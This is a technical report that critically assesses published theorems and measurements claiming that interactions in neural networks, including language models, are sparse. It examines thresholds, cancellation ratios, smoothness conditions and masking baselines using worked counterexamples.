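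The 2024 study also reports AND-only counts for language models, with averages of about 29, 30 and 51 out of 1,024. These are similar to the 2026 counts, which suggests that the number of interactions stays low even without OR terms. But the two studies used different models, sentences and thresholds, and the 2024 counts still include a noise correction. Zhang and colleagues do not report their own counts or R² with AND terms alone.

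They also do not report results for an untrained network, which may still respond quite smoothly to masking despite its random weights. If its list of interactions were just as short, sparsity would come from the architecture and the masking method rather than from what the network learned.

In 2023, Ren and colleagues compared normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones, which are taught to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. The adversarially trained networks needed fewer interactions to reach the same explained ratio. The measurement is therefore sensitive to differences between networks, although both groups in this comparison had learned the task.

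### What the threshold hides

The published counts look alike partly because they leave out the rules behind them:

| Networks | Interactions counted | Threshold for a salient effect | Interactions per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks for tables, text and digits (2023) | AND | None fixed | 10 to 100 sufficed for most networks |
| Networks for tables, images and 3D shapes (2023) | AND, with OR terms used to shorten the list | 5% of the input's largest effect | About 20 to 80 |
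| Three language models (2024) | AND | 5% of the input's largest effect | Averages of 29, 30 and 51 |
| Image, language and 3D-shape networks (2026) | AND and OR | 2% of the average gap between complete and fully masked inputs | Averages of 10.2 to 79.1 |

A threshold based on the largest effect can exclude effects that are large compared with the output. Suppose a score is 1 when an odd number of ten variables is unmasked and 0 otherwise. The AND effect of a set of s variables has size 2^(s−1), so the largest effect is 512 and a threshold of 5% of that is 25.6. Only the 386 sets with six or more variables exceed it. The other 637 interactions count as negligible, although 252 of them have effects of size 16 and the score is never more than 1.

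The arithmetic is different with the 2026 threshold. For the complete input, the effects add up to the gap between the complete and fully masked outputs, apart from the small permitted error. If all the effects are positive, only about 50 can each exceed 2 per cent of that gap. An input with an average gap can therefore have many more than 50 salient interactions only if positive and negative effects cancel.

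A low count can also mean that the effects are numerous and small. Suppose a score depends on ten variables. It starts at 0, and each unmasked variable closes half of the remaining distance to 1, so the score with k variables unmasked is 1 − 2^(−k). One exact description of this score gives each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of variables an OR effect of 1/1,024. These effects are all far below the threshold, so the number of salient interactions is zero. No exact description has a smaller total absolute size, because the effects in any exact description must add up to the difference between the fully unmasked and fully masked scores.

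This description would fail the R² test, because keeping only 100 of the 1,023 equal effects would give an R² of about 0.2. The count and the R² therefore need to be read together, and the R² of 0.997 is the stronger evidence.

Ren and colleagues defend their threshold by arguing that most interactions below it have an effect of exactly zero. Each effect is calculated by adding and subtracting up to 1,024 outputs, and they think it unrealistic that these would nearly cancel by coincidence. But the outputs of a smooth function can nearly cancel systematically, as those of the halving score do. In the same paper, they also describe the strengths of most interactions below the threshold as decreasing roughly exponentially, which suggests that these effects are small but not zero.

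If interaction strength fell exponentially across the whole ranking, though, the counts would be fairly robust to the choice of threshold. For example, if 50 interactions exceeded 5 per cent of the largest effect, about 62 would exceed 2.5 per cent and 77 would exceed 1 per cent. A different threshold would change the reported numbers, but the finding that most interactions are weak would still hold.

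A weak effect may not be negligible in practice. If 3.10 was the largest effect for the diabetes prompt, the 5 per cent threshold was 0.155. An effect of that size on the log odds multiplies the odds by 1.17, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 54 per cent.

### Tolerance, noise correction and choice of inputs

In the 2026 study, the error tolerance ε is also the threshold for counting an interaction as salient. Raising ε tends to lower the count, because the optimiser has more room to shrink effects and the remaining effects are less likely to pass the threshold. Zhang and colleagues use other values of ε in their theoretical calculations, but they report measured counts only for the 2 per cent setting.

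The output corrections that Li and Zhang introduced work in the same direction. The 2024 counts for language models allowed corrections of up to 4 per cent of an input's own gap, so they are weak evidence of how many high-order interactions the raw outputs contain. A graph of the count for tolerances from zero to 5 per cent would show how much the corrections affect it, but none of these studies includes one.

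The selection of inputs may also affect the counts. For the 2024 counts, Ren and colleagues discarded sentences for which the model predicted words such as "the" or "a", and sentences on which masking lowered the log odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. Small irregularities would be largest relative to the real effects in the weak-effect sentences, so these might well have more interactions. The averages describe sentences with a clear prediction, and even among these the counts varied widely. For OPT-1.3B, the mean was 29 and the standard deviation 52, so some sentences must have had far more interactions than the average.

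### Does the size of the model matter?

Zhang and colleagues describe the sparsity of interactions as relatively stable across language models of different sizes. They did not find that larger models use more interactions, as might be expected because larger models can represent more complicated functions. They also did not find that smaller models use more, as could happen if poor training left them with redundant or noisy patterns. They conclude that sparsity is "an intrinsic organizing principle of the network's learned logic" rather than a by-product of size.

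The number of interactions is "relatively stable" across Qwen2.5 models, even though the largest in the study has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest. This suggests that additional parameters don't make outputs respond more erratically to masking ten phrases in a short text. But the reported averages across all the models differ by a factor of almost eight, so "relatively stable" could include considerable variation, and the main text doesn't give a separate count for each size.

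The experiment also uses ten variables for models of every size. A larger model may differ from a smaller one mainly in how it handles long documents, where hundreds of words could interact, and masking ten phrases in a sentence would not reveal that difference. The result shows that model size has little effect on the number of interactions when a short input is divided into ten parts, but not how that number grows when the input has more parts.

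## What does the 2024 sparsity theorem prove?

In their 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of salient AND interactions that a network can have on one input. The bound is low only if the interactions' positive and negative effects don't largely cancel, which the theorem's three assumptions don't guarantee. Two of the assumptions concern only the network's average output at each level of masking, which can rise smoothly even if hundreds of large effects offset one another.

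### The three assumptions

The theorem is about a single input with n variables, and I(S) stands for the AND interaction of a set S. It uses u(S) = v(x_S) − v(x_∅), the change in score from unmasking the variables in S in an otherwise masked input. The average output of order m, written ū^(m), is the mean of u(S) over all sets S of exactly m variables. Ren and colleagues assume that:

1. No interactions exist above some order M, where M is less than n: I(S) = 0 whenever |S| > M.
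2. The average output never falls as more variables become visible (monotonicity): ū^(m′) ≤ ū^(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
3. Masking reduces the average output no faster than a power law with some exponent p > 0: ū^(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū^(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

The paper's abstract states the order limit in a stronger form, as the condition that all high-order derivatives of the output with respect to the input are zero. When the output is expanded as a Taylor series around the baseline values, the interaction of a set S collects the terms that involve every variable in S and no others. An interaction of order M + 1 therefore depends on derivatives of at least that order. For a smooth network, the derivative condition would make the output a polynomial of degree at most M, which is a strong restriction. The proof requires only the weaker condition that interactions of order above M are zero.

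Ren and colleagues defend the order limit with the example of an interaction among 100 variables. Masking any one variable would remove the whole effect. They regard such a complex pattern as overfitting, which a network wouldn't commonly learn.

How much the order limit excludes depends on M. With ten variables, M = 3 leaves 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 possible interactions, so sparsity follows from counting alone and the other assumptions are hardly needed. Ren and colleagues use M = 9 in their experiments, which leaves 1,022 of the 1,023 non-empty sets and excludes only the interaction among all ten variables.

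Monotonicity is less demanding, because a particular word may lower the score of the correct answer as long as revealing more words raises the score on average.

The power-law assumption restricts a network only if p is small. With p = 1, masking half of the variables must leave at least half of the average output. With p = 1.5 it must leave at least 35 per cent, and with p = 10 only 0.1 per cent. If the average output is monotonic and ū^(1) is positive, some value of p always satisfies the assumption, because it constrains only finitely many ratios.

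Some very sparse functions fail this assumption. If a network's score came from a single AND interaction between two words, unmasking only one word would not change the score. Then ū^(1) would be zero and no value of p would fit, even though one interaction would describe the function completely. The invented scores for "Take it easy" need a p of about 5, because most of the score appears only when the third word is unmasked. Sparsity therefore doesn't require all three assumptions, but whether they are enough to produce it depends on the proof.

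### From average outputs to order totals

The proof adds up all the effects of each order, calling the total for order k A^(k):

A^(k) = Σ_{|S|=k} I(S)

A given set of k variables lies inside a randomly chosen set of m variables with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k). The average output of order m therefore includes that fraction of each total:

ū^(m) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A^(k)

Ren and colleagues give an example with five variables, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when masked. The score is x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, so there are five interactions, each with an effect of 1, and the effects total 2, 2 and 1 for orders 1, 2 and 3. With three variables visible, the average score is (3/5) × 2 + (3/10) × 2 + (1/10) × 1 = 1.9. The paper gives 1.8 because its list of outputs has a 0 in place of a 1 for one of the ten sets of three variables. From zero to five visible variables, the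 average scores are 0, 0.4, 1, 1.9, 3.2 and 5. All three assumptions hold, with M = 3 and p = 2.

The calculation also works in reverse:

A^(k) = C(n, k) · Σ_{j=0}^{k} (−1)^(k−j) C(k, j) ū^(j)

The averages and the order totals thus contain the same information. Monotonicity and the power law are conditions on the averages, so they can restrict the order totals but not how each total is divided among individual interactions. For example, ten variables have 252 subsets of size five, and the averages determine only the sum of those subsets' effects.

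To limit the totals, Ren and colleagues first limit the averages. Setting m′ = 1 in the power law gives ū^(m) ≤ m^p · ū^(1), and monotonicity gives ū^(m) ≥ 0. Every average therefore lies between 0 and n^p · ū^(1). From this they derive an expression for each order total:

A^(k) = (λ^(k) · n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n) · ū^(1), where |λ^(k)| ≤ 1

When p is between 1 and 2, the lower-power terms reduce to a single number smaller than n. If δ is close to zero, each total is at most roughly n^p times ū^(1), or about 32 times ū^(1) when n = 10 and p = 1.5. In the five-variable example, the totals are 5, 5 and 2.5 times ū^(1), well below n^p = 25.

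### From order totals to a number of interactions

A small total can come from a few effects or from many effects that cancel. To account for this, Ren and colleagues introduce a ratio η^(k) for each order, the net sum of the effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. Its absolute value is the cancellation ratio:

|η^(k)| = |A^(k)| / Σ_{|S|=k} |I(S)|

The ratio is 1 if all the effects of that order have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely.

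Let R^(k) be the number of interactions of order k whose absolute effect is at least τ. Together they contribute at least τ · R^(k) to the summed absolute effects, so

R^(k) ≤ Σ_{|S|=k} |I(S)| / τ = |A^(k)| / (τ · |η^(k)|)

In the five-variable example, every effect is positive, so the ratio is 1 for each order that has interactions. With a threshold of 0.5, the theorem gives upper bounds of 4, 4 and 2 on the number of salient interactions of orders one, two and three. The actual numbers are 2, 2 and 1.

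The inequality in this step holds for any list of numbers. If the absolute values add up to 10, for example, at most 200 of them can be 0.05 or larger. The equality just rearranges the definition of the cancellation ratio. If the ratio is measured from a network's interactions, A^(k) cancels out of the formula, leaving the sum of the absolute effects divided by the threshold. Calculating that sum already requires the individual interactions whose number the theorem is supposed to predict. Predicting that number takes separate reasons to believe that A^(k) is small and that the cancellation ratio is not, and none of the assumptions limits the ratio.

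### A smooth average with 262 equal interactions

A function invented for this report shows what can go wrong. It has ten variables, each of which contributes 0.1 to the score. Each of the 252 sets of five variables also has an AND interaction, which is +0.1 for 126 of the sets and −0.1 for the other 126.

The fifth-order effects add up to zero, so they disappear from every average, leaving the straight line ū^(m) = m/10. All three assumptions hold, with M = 5 and p = 1. Yet the function has 262 interactions of the same size, so no threshold could separate a few salient ones from the rest.

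This is consistent with the theorem, because the cancellation ratio of the fifth order is zero and the theorem therefore sets no limit on the number of fifth-order interactions. But it does mean that the three assumptions alone don't imply sparsity.

The invented function responds erratically to masking, but its averages don't show this. If the signs are assigned at random, outputs with eight variables visible typically differ from their average of 0.8 by about 0.66. Ren and colleagues plot this kind of spread for language models and say that its size doesn't affect their proof, because the proof relies only on averages. For the same reason, the proof can't rule out the invented function. Also assuming a limit on the spread would at least cap the size of the effects that could cancel in this way.

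The example does not require a rare choice of signs. If a coin toss decided each of the 252 signs, about one function in ten would satisfy the assumptions with p no higher than 1.5. The share would be larger if the effects were smaller than 0.1, because an imbalance between the signs would change the averages less.

### How the authors treat cancellation

Ren and colleagues distinguish two cases. In Case 1, the cancellation ratio is much larger than 1/n, and the number of salient interactions of order k is at most of the order of n^(p+δ)/(τ|η^(k)|). They describe this as much less than the number of possible interactions "in most cases". In Case 2, positive and negative effects almost cancel. They accept that the bound is then much higher, but argue that it is still far below the number of possible interactions unless the cancellation ratio is exponentially small.

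On their project page, Ren and colleagues conclude that interactions are sparse if the positive and negative ones do not fully cancel out. This summary is accurate as long as δ is also small.

Their reply is reasonable for inputs with many variables. If p, δ and the cancellation ratio stay steady as n grows, the bound grows more slowly than the number of possible interactions of any order above p + δ. But with n = 10, it takes less cancellation for the bound to exceed that number. If p = 1.5, δ = 0 and the threshold equals ū^(1), a cancellation ratio of 0.1 raises the leading term of the bound to 316, more than the 252 possible interactions of order five.

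Random irregularities would also fall under the exception for exponentially small ratios. If many effects of similar size have random signs, the cancellation ratio is typically about 1 divided by the square root of their number, or about 0.06 for 252 interactions. For orders near n/2, the number of interactions grows exponentially with n, so the ratio shrinks exponentially.

Later work from the same group suggests that such cancellation occurs in practice. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked the interactions of several image classifiers and a BERT model during training in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*. For a randomly initialised network, they model the positive and negative effects of each order as equally strong in total, which implies a cancellation ratio near zero. In experiments on image classifiers, training first removed most of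 these interactions and left mainly low-order ones. When the networks began to overfit, "mutually offsetting" high-order interactions appeared.

This evidence supports applying Ren and colleagues' theorem to networks whose training stops before overfitting, but weakens the case for applying it to overfitted ones. It doesn't show how much cancellation occurs on a particular input, because Cheng and colleagues report strengths averaged over many inputs. Ren and colleagues report no measurements of the cancellation ratio in 2024. Zhang and colleagues measure a different version of it in their August 2026 synthesis.

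Papers that rely on the theorem tend to leave out the qualification about cancellation. In the main text of their 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues write that only O(n^p) interactions have salient effects, with p between 1.5 and 2, but omit the cancellation ratio, the threshold and δ. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on pruning, call the three conditions sufficient for sparsity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) likewise treats sparsity as proven under "three common conditions". *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) applies the result to AND and OR interactions together, although the theorem covers only AND interactions.

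### Orders can also cancel one another

Even without cancellation within any order, the theorem gives a low bound only if δ is small. In the proof, δ initially just describes how large the totals are. Ren and colleagues write each A^(k)/ū^(1) in base n and merge the leading digits into one term of the form ±n^(p+δ^(k)). They then define δ as the largest of the δ^(k).

To limit δ, the proof inserts the totals back into the formula for the averages, which can't exceed n^p · ū^(1). Ignoring the lower powers of n, this gives n^δ ≤ 1/λ when λ is positive, where λ is a weighted sum of the λ^(k) across orders. A lemma guarantees that λ is nonzero for at least one level of masking, but it could still be very close to zero. This happens when the totals of different orders are large and have opposite signs, and the limit on δ is then too high to be useful.

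Another invented function, with ten variables, shows the effect. Its score depends only on how many variables are visible: 0 with none, 1 with one to three, and 85/84 (about 1.012) with four or more. The average scores never fall as more variables become visible, and they satisfy the power law with p = 1. The interaction among all ten variables is exactly zero, so the order limit holds with M = 9.

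Each of the other 1,022 non-empty sets has an AND effect between one third and 1 in size. Effects of the same order are identical, so every order that has interactions has a cancellation ratio of 1. The totals for orders one to five are 10, −45, 120, −207.5 and 240, which largely offset one another. With p = 1, n^p · ū^(1) is 10, so the fifth-order total is 24 times as large. The theorem still holds for this function only because δ is about 1.4.

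This example is weaker evidence against the group's broader claim, because a single OR interaction among all ten variables describes the function to within about 1.2 per cent. Extracting AND and OR interactions together would therefore give a very short list. Ren and colleagues anticipate such cases, arguing that a high-order OR can count as a single concept and that it violates the order limit. A pure OR of ten variables does violate the limit, but with M = 9, adjusting some of the outputs by about 1 per cent is enough to satisfy it.

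### What the checks on language models found

Ren and colleagues tested the assumptions on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. Their test sentences came from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia. They used sentences with a clear prediction and treated ten meaningful words in each as variables.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
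| Sentences with monotonic averages | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average number of salient interactions in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average number in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The value of p was around 0.9 to 1.5, so masking half of the ten words typically left at least a third of the average output. These results support monotonicity and a power law with a small exponent for most of the sentences tested.

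The remaining sentences had about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient interactions as the monotonic ones, so monotonicity is associated with fewer interactions. But even the highest average, 80, is only 8 per cent of the 1,024 sets. The theorem doesn't apply to these sentences, so something other than monotonicity must be limiting their number of interactions. It may also limit the number in the monotonic sentences.

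Ren and colleagues attribute the failures of monotonicity to incomplete training, because the diversity of sentences makes a language model hard to train fully. That may be part of the explanation, but even a well-trained model should sometimes become less confident as it is given more of a sentence, for instance when an additional word makes a different continuation more plausible.

The paper's counts also allow a rough check of the order limit. The table includes interactions of all ten orders, but Ren and colleagues count only orders one to nine when they compare the results with the bound. The averages in this second count are lower by 0.33 for OPT-1.3B, 0.18 for LLaMA-7B and 0.03 for Aquila-7B. If both counts cover the same monotonic sentences, as their almost identical standard deviations suggest, the ten-word interaction was salient in about a third of the sentences for OPT-1.3B, 18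 per cent for LLaMA-7B and 3 per cent for Aquila-7B. In those sentences, the only interaction that the assumption requires to be zero exceeded the threshold even after the noise correction.

The comparison with the upper bound is harder to interpret. In a small network trained on television news data, Ren and colleagues also found 54 salient interactions on average, compared with an average bound of 229. In all four networks, the average bound was about four to seven times the average count. They conclude that real interactions are even sparser than the theorem requires.

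The paper doesn't explain how the cancellation ratio used to calculate the bounds was chosen. If it was measured from the extracted interactions, the bound is the sum of the absolute effects divided by the threshold. For the language models, the threshold was 5 per cent of the largest effect, so an average bound of 198 would mean that the absolute effects typically add up to about ten times the largest one. That would describe the measured interactions without relying on the three assumptions. If the ratio was instead set to 1, the result would not be a guaranteed upper bound, because effects of the same order can have opposite signs.

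The bounds are also loose compared with simple counting. A network with no interactions above order three could have at most 175 on a ten-variable input, fewer than any of the four bounds. Direct evidence that interactions above order three are negligible would therefore support sparsity better than the theorem does in these experiments.

Ren and colleagues point out that one can test the assumptions about averages without running all 2^n masked samples, by drawing a limited number of random masks for each order. The same samples could be used to estimate the averages and hence the order totals, though less precisely at higher orders. One could not estimate the cancellation ratio from them, because it depends on the absolute values of individual interactions.

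### When do the authors expect interactions not to be sparse?

Ren and colleagues argue that sparsity comes from the task. If a task requires a network to respond smoothly to partly hidden inputs, they expect a well-trained network to have few interactions, whatever its architecture. Their proof uses only the network's outputs, but architecture could still matter by affecting whether a network satisfies the proof's assumptions.

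They list several situations in which interactions may not be sparse, and argue that each violates at least one assumption. Apart from high-order OR relations, these are:

- outputs that contain random noise
- outputs whose sign depends on whether the number of visible variables is odd or even
- outputs that vary periodically, such as the sine of the sum of the visible variables
- tasks in which the answer depends on every variable

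The argument relies on the order limit to rule out noise, because noise produces interactions of every order. But with ten variables and M = 9, the order limit only requires the ten-variable interaction, an alternating sum of outputs, to be zero. The other two assumptions concern averages of up to 252 outputs, and averaging removes much of the noise. A function could therefore contain noise that creates many interactions and still satisfy all three assumptions, as long as its ten-variable interaction is zero. Ren and colleagues recommend correcting the outputs for small noise first, but the theorem doesn't justify that step.

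The network trained on the parity task is an example of the last case. It classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, and its value of p was between about 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. With p = 9.9, the power law allows the average output to fall to 0.1 per cent of its value when half the digits are masked, and n^p is about eight billion. The theorem therefore sets no useful limit on the number of interactions in this network.

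Ren and colleagues expected this result for a task that depends on every digit, and it shows that p can distinguish the parity network from the language models. But without a count of the parity network's interactions, it doesn't show that a large p means many interactions. The invented scores for "Take it easy" also need a large p, although two interactions describe them completely. For ten variables, n^p reaches 1,000 when p = 3, so above that value the theorem does almost nothing to establish whether an input has two interactions or a thousand.

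## Do the two conditions of 2026 give a stronger result?

In their August 2026 synthesis, Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on order and the power law. They keep monotonicity and add the condition that the average output changes smoothly as more variables are unmasked. The new result applies to more functions than the 2024 theorem and covers AND and OR interactions together. But part of it is a simulation rather than a proof, and it still limits the number of interactions only when combined with a measured cancellation ratio.

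### Monotonicity and smoothness

Both conditions concern the average output of order k, written v̄^(k), for a single input. Zhang and colleagues set the fully masked score to 0 and keep the complete score below 1, so that inputs are on a common scale. They then require:

1. Monotonicity: v̄^(k) < v̄^(k′) whenever k < k′.
2. Smoothness: |v̄^(k+2) − 2v̄^(k+1) + v̄^(k)| ≤ C/n for every k from 0 to n − 2, where C is a constant.

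The expression in the second condition is a second difference, which measures how much the gain from unmasking one more variable changes from one level to the next. If three successive averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the gains are 0.1 and 0.2, so the second difference is 0.1.

The condition is stricter when C is smaller. When the complete score is close to 1, the average gain per variable is about 1/n, so C = 1 allows the gain to change by as much as the average gain in one step. If C is as large as n, the condition excludes nothing, because the gains of a monotonic curve between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1.

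The smoothness condition partly replaces the old limit on order. Suppose a single AND interaction among s of ten variables produces the whole score. The second difference of the average output is then largest just before the input is complete, where it equals s(s − 1)/90. The function satisfies the smoothness condition if C is at least 0.2 for a pair of variables, 0.7 for three, 2.2 for five and 10 for all ten. A small C therefore rules out a dominant high-order AND interaction but permits weak ones, which is more realistic than requiring every interaction above some order to be exactly zero.

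The smoothness condition that replaces the power law is fairly weak. With ten variables and C = 1, the average output can stay very close to zero until six variables are visible, then rise to 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 as the last four are revealed. Such a network would lose nearly all its confidence when four of the ten variables were masked, whereas the power law with p = 1.5 would require it to keep at least 46 per cent.

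Like the 2024 assumptions, the new conditions restrict only averages, so they don't rule out large effects that cancel within an order. The invented function with 262 equal interactions satisfies both conditions for any C, because all its second differences are zero.

### From a curve of averages to a bound

The bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M/(ηε)

where ε is both the error tolerance and the threshold for a salient effect, η is the cancellation ratio, and M is a number calculated from the averages.

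To calculate M, Zhang and colleagues use order totals like those in the 2024 proof, with A_and^(k) for AND effects and A_or^(k) for OR effects. These totals determine the logical model's average output with i variables unmasked:

h̄^(i) = Σ_k [C(i, k)/C(n, k)] · A_and^(k) + Σ_k [1 − C(n−i, k)/C(n, k)] · A_or^(k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n, and is unrelated to the smoothness constant. The AND part is the same as in 2024. In the OR part, the bracketed term is the probability that a randomly chosen set of i variables contains at least one of the interaction's variables.

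M is the smallest value of Σ_k |A_and^(k)| + |A_or^(k)| for which every h̄^(i) is within ε of the network's average v̄^(i). For ten variables, finding M means choosing 21 order totals to match 11 averages, which a computer can do very quickly, whereas extracting the interactions means choosing 2,047 numbers to match 1,024 outputs.

As in 2024, the last step divides the sum of all absolute effects by the threshold. But η is now the sum of the absolute order totals divided by the sum of the absolute individual effects, and both sums cover all orders and both types of interaction. Dividing the sum of the absolute order totals by η therefore gives the sum of the absolute individual effects.

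"Take it easy" shows how loose the bound can be. Dividing its invented scores by 2.5 gives averages of 0, 0.07, 0.13 and 1. AND totals of 0.2 for order one and 0.8 for order three reproduce them exactly. With ε = 0.02, a second total of 0.78 is still accurate enough, so M is 0.98. No effects cancel, so η is 1 and the bound U is 0.98/0.02 = 49. The sentence has two interactions, and its three variables allow only 14 AND and OR interactions in all. The bound is high because it allows for the whole score to consist of effects barely above the threshold.

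Calculating M directly fixes one weakness of the 2024 theorem, whose bound was loose when the totals of different orders offset one another. For the invented function that showed this, M is only about 1, because a single OR interaction fits the function within the tolerance.

### What the simulation found

M varies from one curve of averages to another. Zhang and colleagues choose values for n, C and ε, draw 10,000 curves uniformly at random from those that satisfy both conditions, and report the 95th percentile of M. They chose the range of C to match values they had observed in real networks. They do not derive a general formula for the size of M.

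The 95th percentile of M was at most 7.8 in one group of settings and at most 108.5 in another. Zhang and colleagues compare these values with the number of possible interactions, 2^(n+1), and conclude that a remarkably sparse set of interactions matches the outputs of most networks. They call M "a practical estimator of interaction sparsity".

But M is an amount of output score, while 2^(n+1) is a number of interactions. M has to be divided by ηε before the two can be compared. With the mean η for language models, 0.376, and the 2 per cent tolerance used in the experiments, an M of 7.8 gives

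U = 7.8/(0.376 × 0.02) ≈ 1,037

If this M applies to an input with ten variables, the bound is about half of the 2,046 possible interactions and 13 times 79.1, the highest average count in the same paper. With the mean η for image networks, 0.247, the bound rises to about 1,579. With an M of 108.5 and the mean η for language models, the bound is about 14,400. That is less than the number of possible interactions only when an input has at least 13 variables.

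These values are pessimistic because most sampled curves have a smaller M and the percentiles are maxima over several settings. Even so, M can't be much below 1 when the complete score is close to 1, because the order totals must add up to that score within the tolerance. So with ε = 0.02, the lowest possible bound for such an input is about 130 at the language-model mean and 198 at the image-network mean. A bound of 130 out of 2,046 would be a meaningful limit, though still well above the measured averages.

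### A percentile is not a guarantee

A theorem about every network that satisfies the conditions would need the largest possible M. The reported value is the 95th percentile, so up to 500 of the 10,000 sampled curves have a larger M, and the percentile doesn't limit how much larger.

The percentile also depends on how the curves were sampled. Each curve represents all the networks and inputs that share those averages, but there is no reason to expect trained networks to produce every permitted curve equally often. The simulation overstates M if real curves are smoother than most sampled ones, and may understate it if training favours an unusual shape, such as a long plateau followed by a steep rise.

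Researchers could replace the percentile with a guarantee: a worst-case value of M that holds for every network meeting the two conditions. For fixed n, C and ε, the permitted curves form a bounded region with flat sides, and M is a convex function of the averages, so M reaches its largest value at a corner of the region. For small n, it should be possible to find that value by searching the corners.

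A simpler check would be to calculate M for the real inputs and compare each input's M and U with its number of extracted interactions. This would show whether the theory predicts which inputs need longer lists. Zhang and colleagues already have the averages, because they ran the networks on all masked versions of these inputs. The main text and methods don't include the comparison, although Ren and colleagues made a similar one in 2024.

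### How often do real networks meet both conditions?

Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions on their image networks, language models and 3D-shape classifier. They report that both hold "for the majority of input samples", without giving a percentage in the main text or methods. The share could be close to the 84 to 90 per cent of sentences that met monotonicity alone in 2024, or not far above half. A percentage would also need a stated value of C, since a large C makes the smoothness condition easy to meet.

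They expect the conditions to be common because each average combines many masked samples, which smooths out irregular outputs. This argument is strongest in the middle of the curve. With ten variables, v̄^(5) averages 252 outputs, but v̄^(1) and v̄^(9) average only ten each, and the two endpoints are single outputs. Averaging would therefore do little to smooth out a sharp change when the last variable appears, as in "Take it easy".

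For image networks, Zhang and colleagues also used different variables to test the conditions than to count interactions. To count interactions, they divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks, selected the ten with the highest average activation and left the other 15 unmasked throughout. To test the conditions, they grouped all 25 blocks into 13 variables, 12 pairs and one single block, and ran the network on all 8,192 combinations of masked and unmasked variables. A network could respond smoothly when the whole map is gradually masked and less smoothly when only the ten most active blocks are, or the reverse. The test therefore doesn't establish that the conditions held for the ten blocks whose interactions were sparse.

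### Cancellation is measured, not ruled out

The most useful new evidence concerns η, which Ren and colleagues did not report in 2024:

| | Language models | Image networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean η | 0.376 | 0.247 |
| Samples with η above 0.1 | More than 96.6% | More than 86.9% |

Near-total cancellation is therefore uncommon in the interactions extracted from these networks. The invented function with 262 interactions would be one of the few exceptions, because its η is about 0.04 when it is described by its AND effects.

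The exceptions matter more for image networks, where up to 13 per cent of samples have an η of 0.1 or less. For those samples, U is at least ten times M/ε. That makes U at least 490 interactions even when M is 0.98, and at least 3,900, more than exist, when M is 7.8. Mean values of η also make the typical bound look tighter than it is, because U depends on 1/η and a few very small ratios can raise its average considerably.

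A moderate η is partly a result of having few interactions. If all 2,046 possible effects on a ten-variable input were equal in size and random in sign, η would be about 0.07. If only 50 such AND effects existed, ten in each of five orders, η would be about 0.25, because small groups of random signs cancel less completely. This is almost the same as the mean for image networks. A mean η of 0.25 is therefore compatible with entirely random signs if there are already few interactions, so it would be circular to use the measured η to explain why there are few.

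The fitting procedure also tends to raise η, because it minimises the sum of absolute effects, which is the denominator of η. If two descriptions fit the outputs equally well, the procedure will often select the one with less cancellation.

Another problem is that U can be lower than the limit the argument supports, because the methods section combines a measured η with a separately minimised M. The extracted interactions match every output within ε, so they also match the averages within ε. The sum of the absolute values of their order totals must therefore be at least M, but it may be larger. A guaranteed limit on the number of extracted interactions needs this sum in the numerator. If the sum were 1.5 and M were 1, an η of 0.376 and an ε of 0.02 would give a limit of about 199, whereas U would be 133.

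Using the extracted totals would make the bound valid but circular, like the 2024 bound, because researchers who have those totals can count the salient interactions directly.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not derive the distribution of η theoretically. To predict sparsity from the network's average behaviour, they would need a third condition that limits cancellation and that researchers could check without extracting the interactions. A limit on the spread of outputs at each level of masking is one candidate.

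## How much do the results depend on how inputs are masked?

Each list of interactions is computed for a particular network, input and baseline, so changing the baseline alone can change the list. The Shanghai group has found short lists with several kinds of masking, so one favorable choice of baseline can't explain them all. But it has rarely compared baselines on the same inputs, and many of its experiments leave most of the input unmasked throughout, which can hide interactions.

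### One function, three baselines

Take the function v = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1), and mask a variable by replacing its value with a baseline:

| Baseline values | Both masked | Only x₁ visible | Only x₂ visible | Both visible | AND effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 for the pair |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 for x₁, 0.25 for x₂, 0.25 for the pair |
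| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

In every row, the effects and the fully masked score reproduce the outputs exactly. With a baseline of 0, masking either variable makes the product 0, so the only effect is the interaction between them. With a baseline of 0.5, masking only halves each value, so each variable also has an effect of its own, making three effects in total. Allowing OR terms would reduce the three effects only to two.

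In the last row, the baseline equals the input, so masking changes nothing and there are no interactions to find. Likewise, a single variable whose value equals its baseline can't belong to any interaction. The group masks parts of handwritten digits by setting their pixels to zero, which is black. Empty parts of the image are already black, so they can't belong to any interaction, even though the gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8.

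Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, consider a function that multiplies several terms, each of which is zero when its variable has the correct baseline value. They prove that the function has one interaction when all the baselines are correct, but can have up to 2^m when m of them are incorrect.

Their example is the function w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at the input (3, 4). Baseline values of 2 and 3 give a single effect of w for the pair. Baseline values of 1 and 1 give effects of −4w for x_p, −3w for x_q and 6w for the pair, plus a constant of 2w. These add up to the same output, w, but each variable on its own now seems to have a large effect of the opposite sign.

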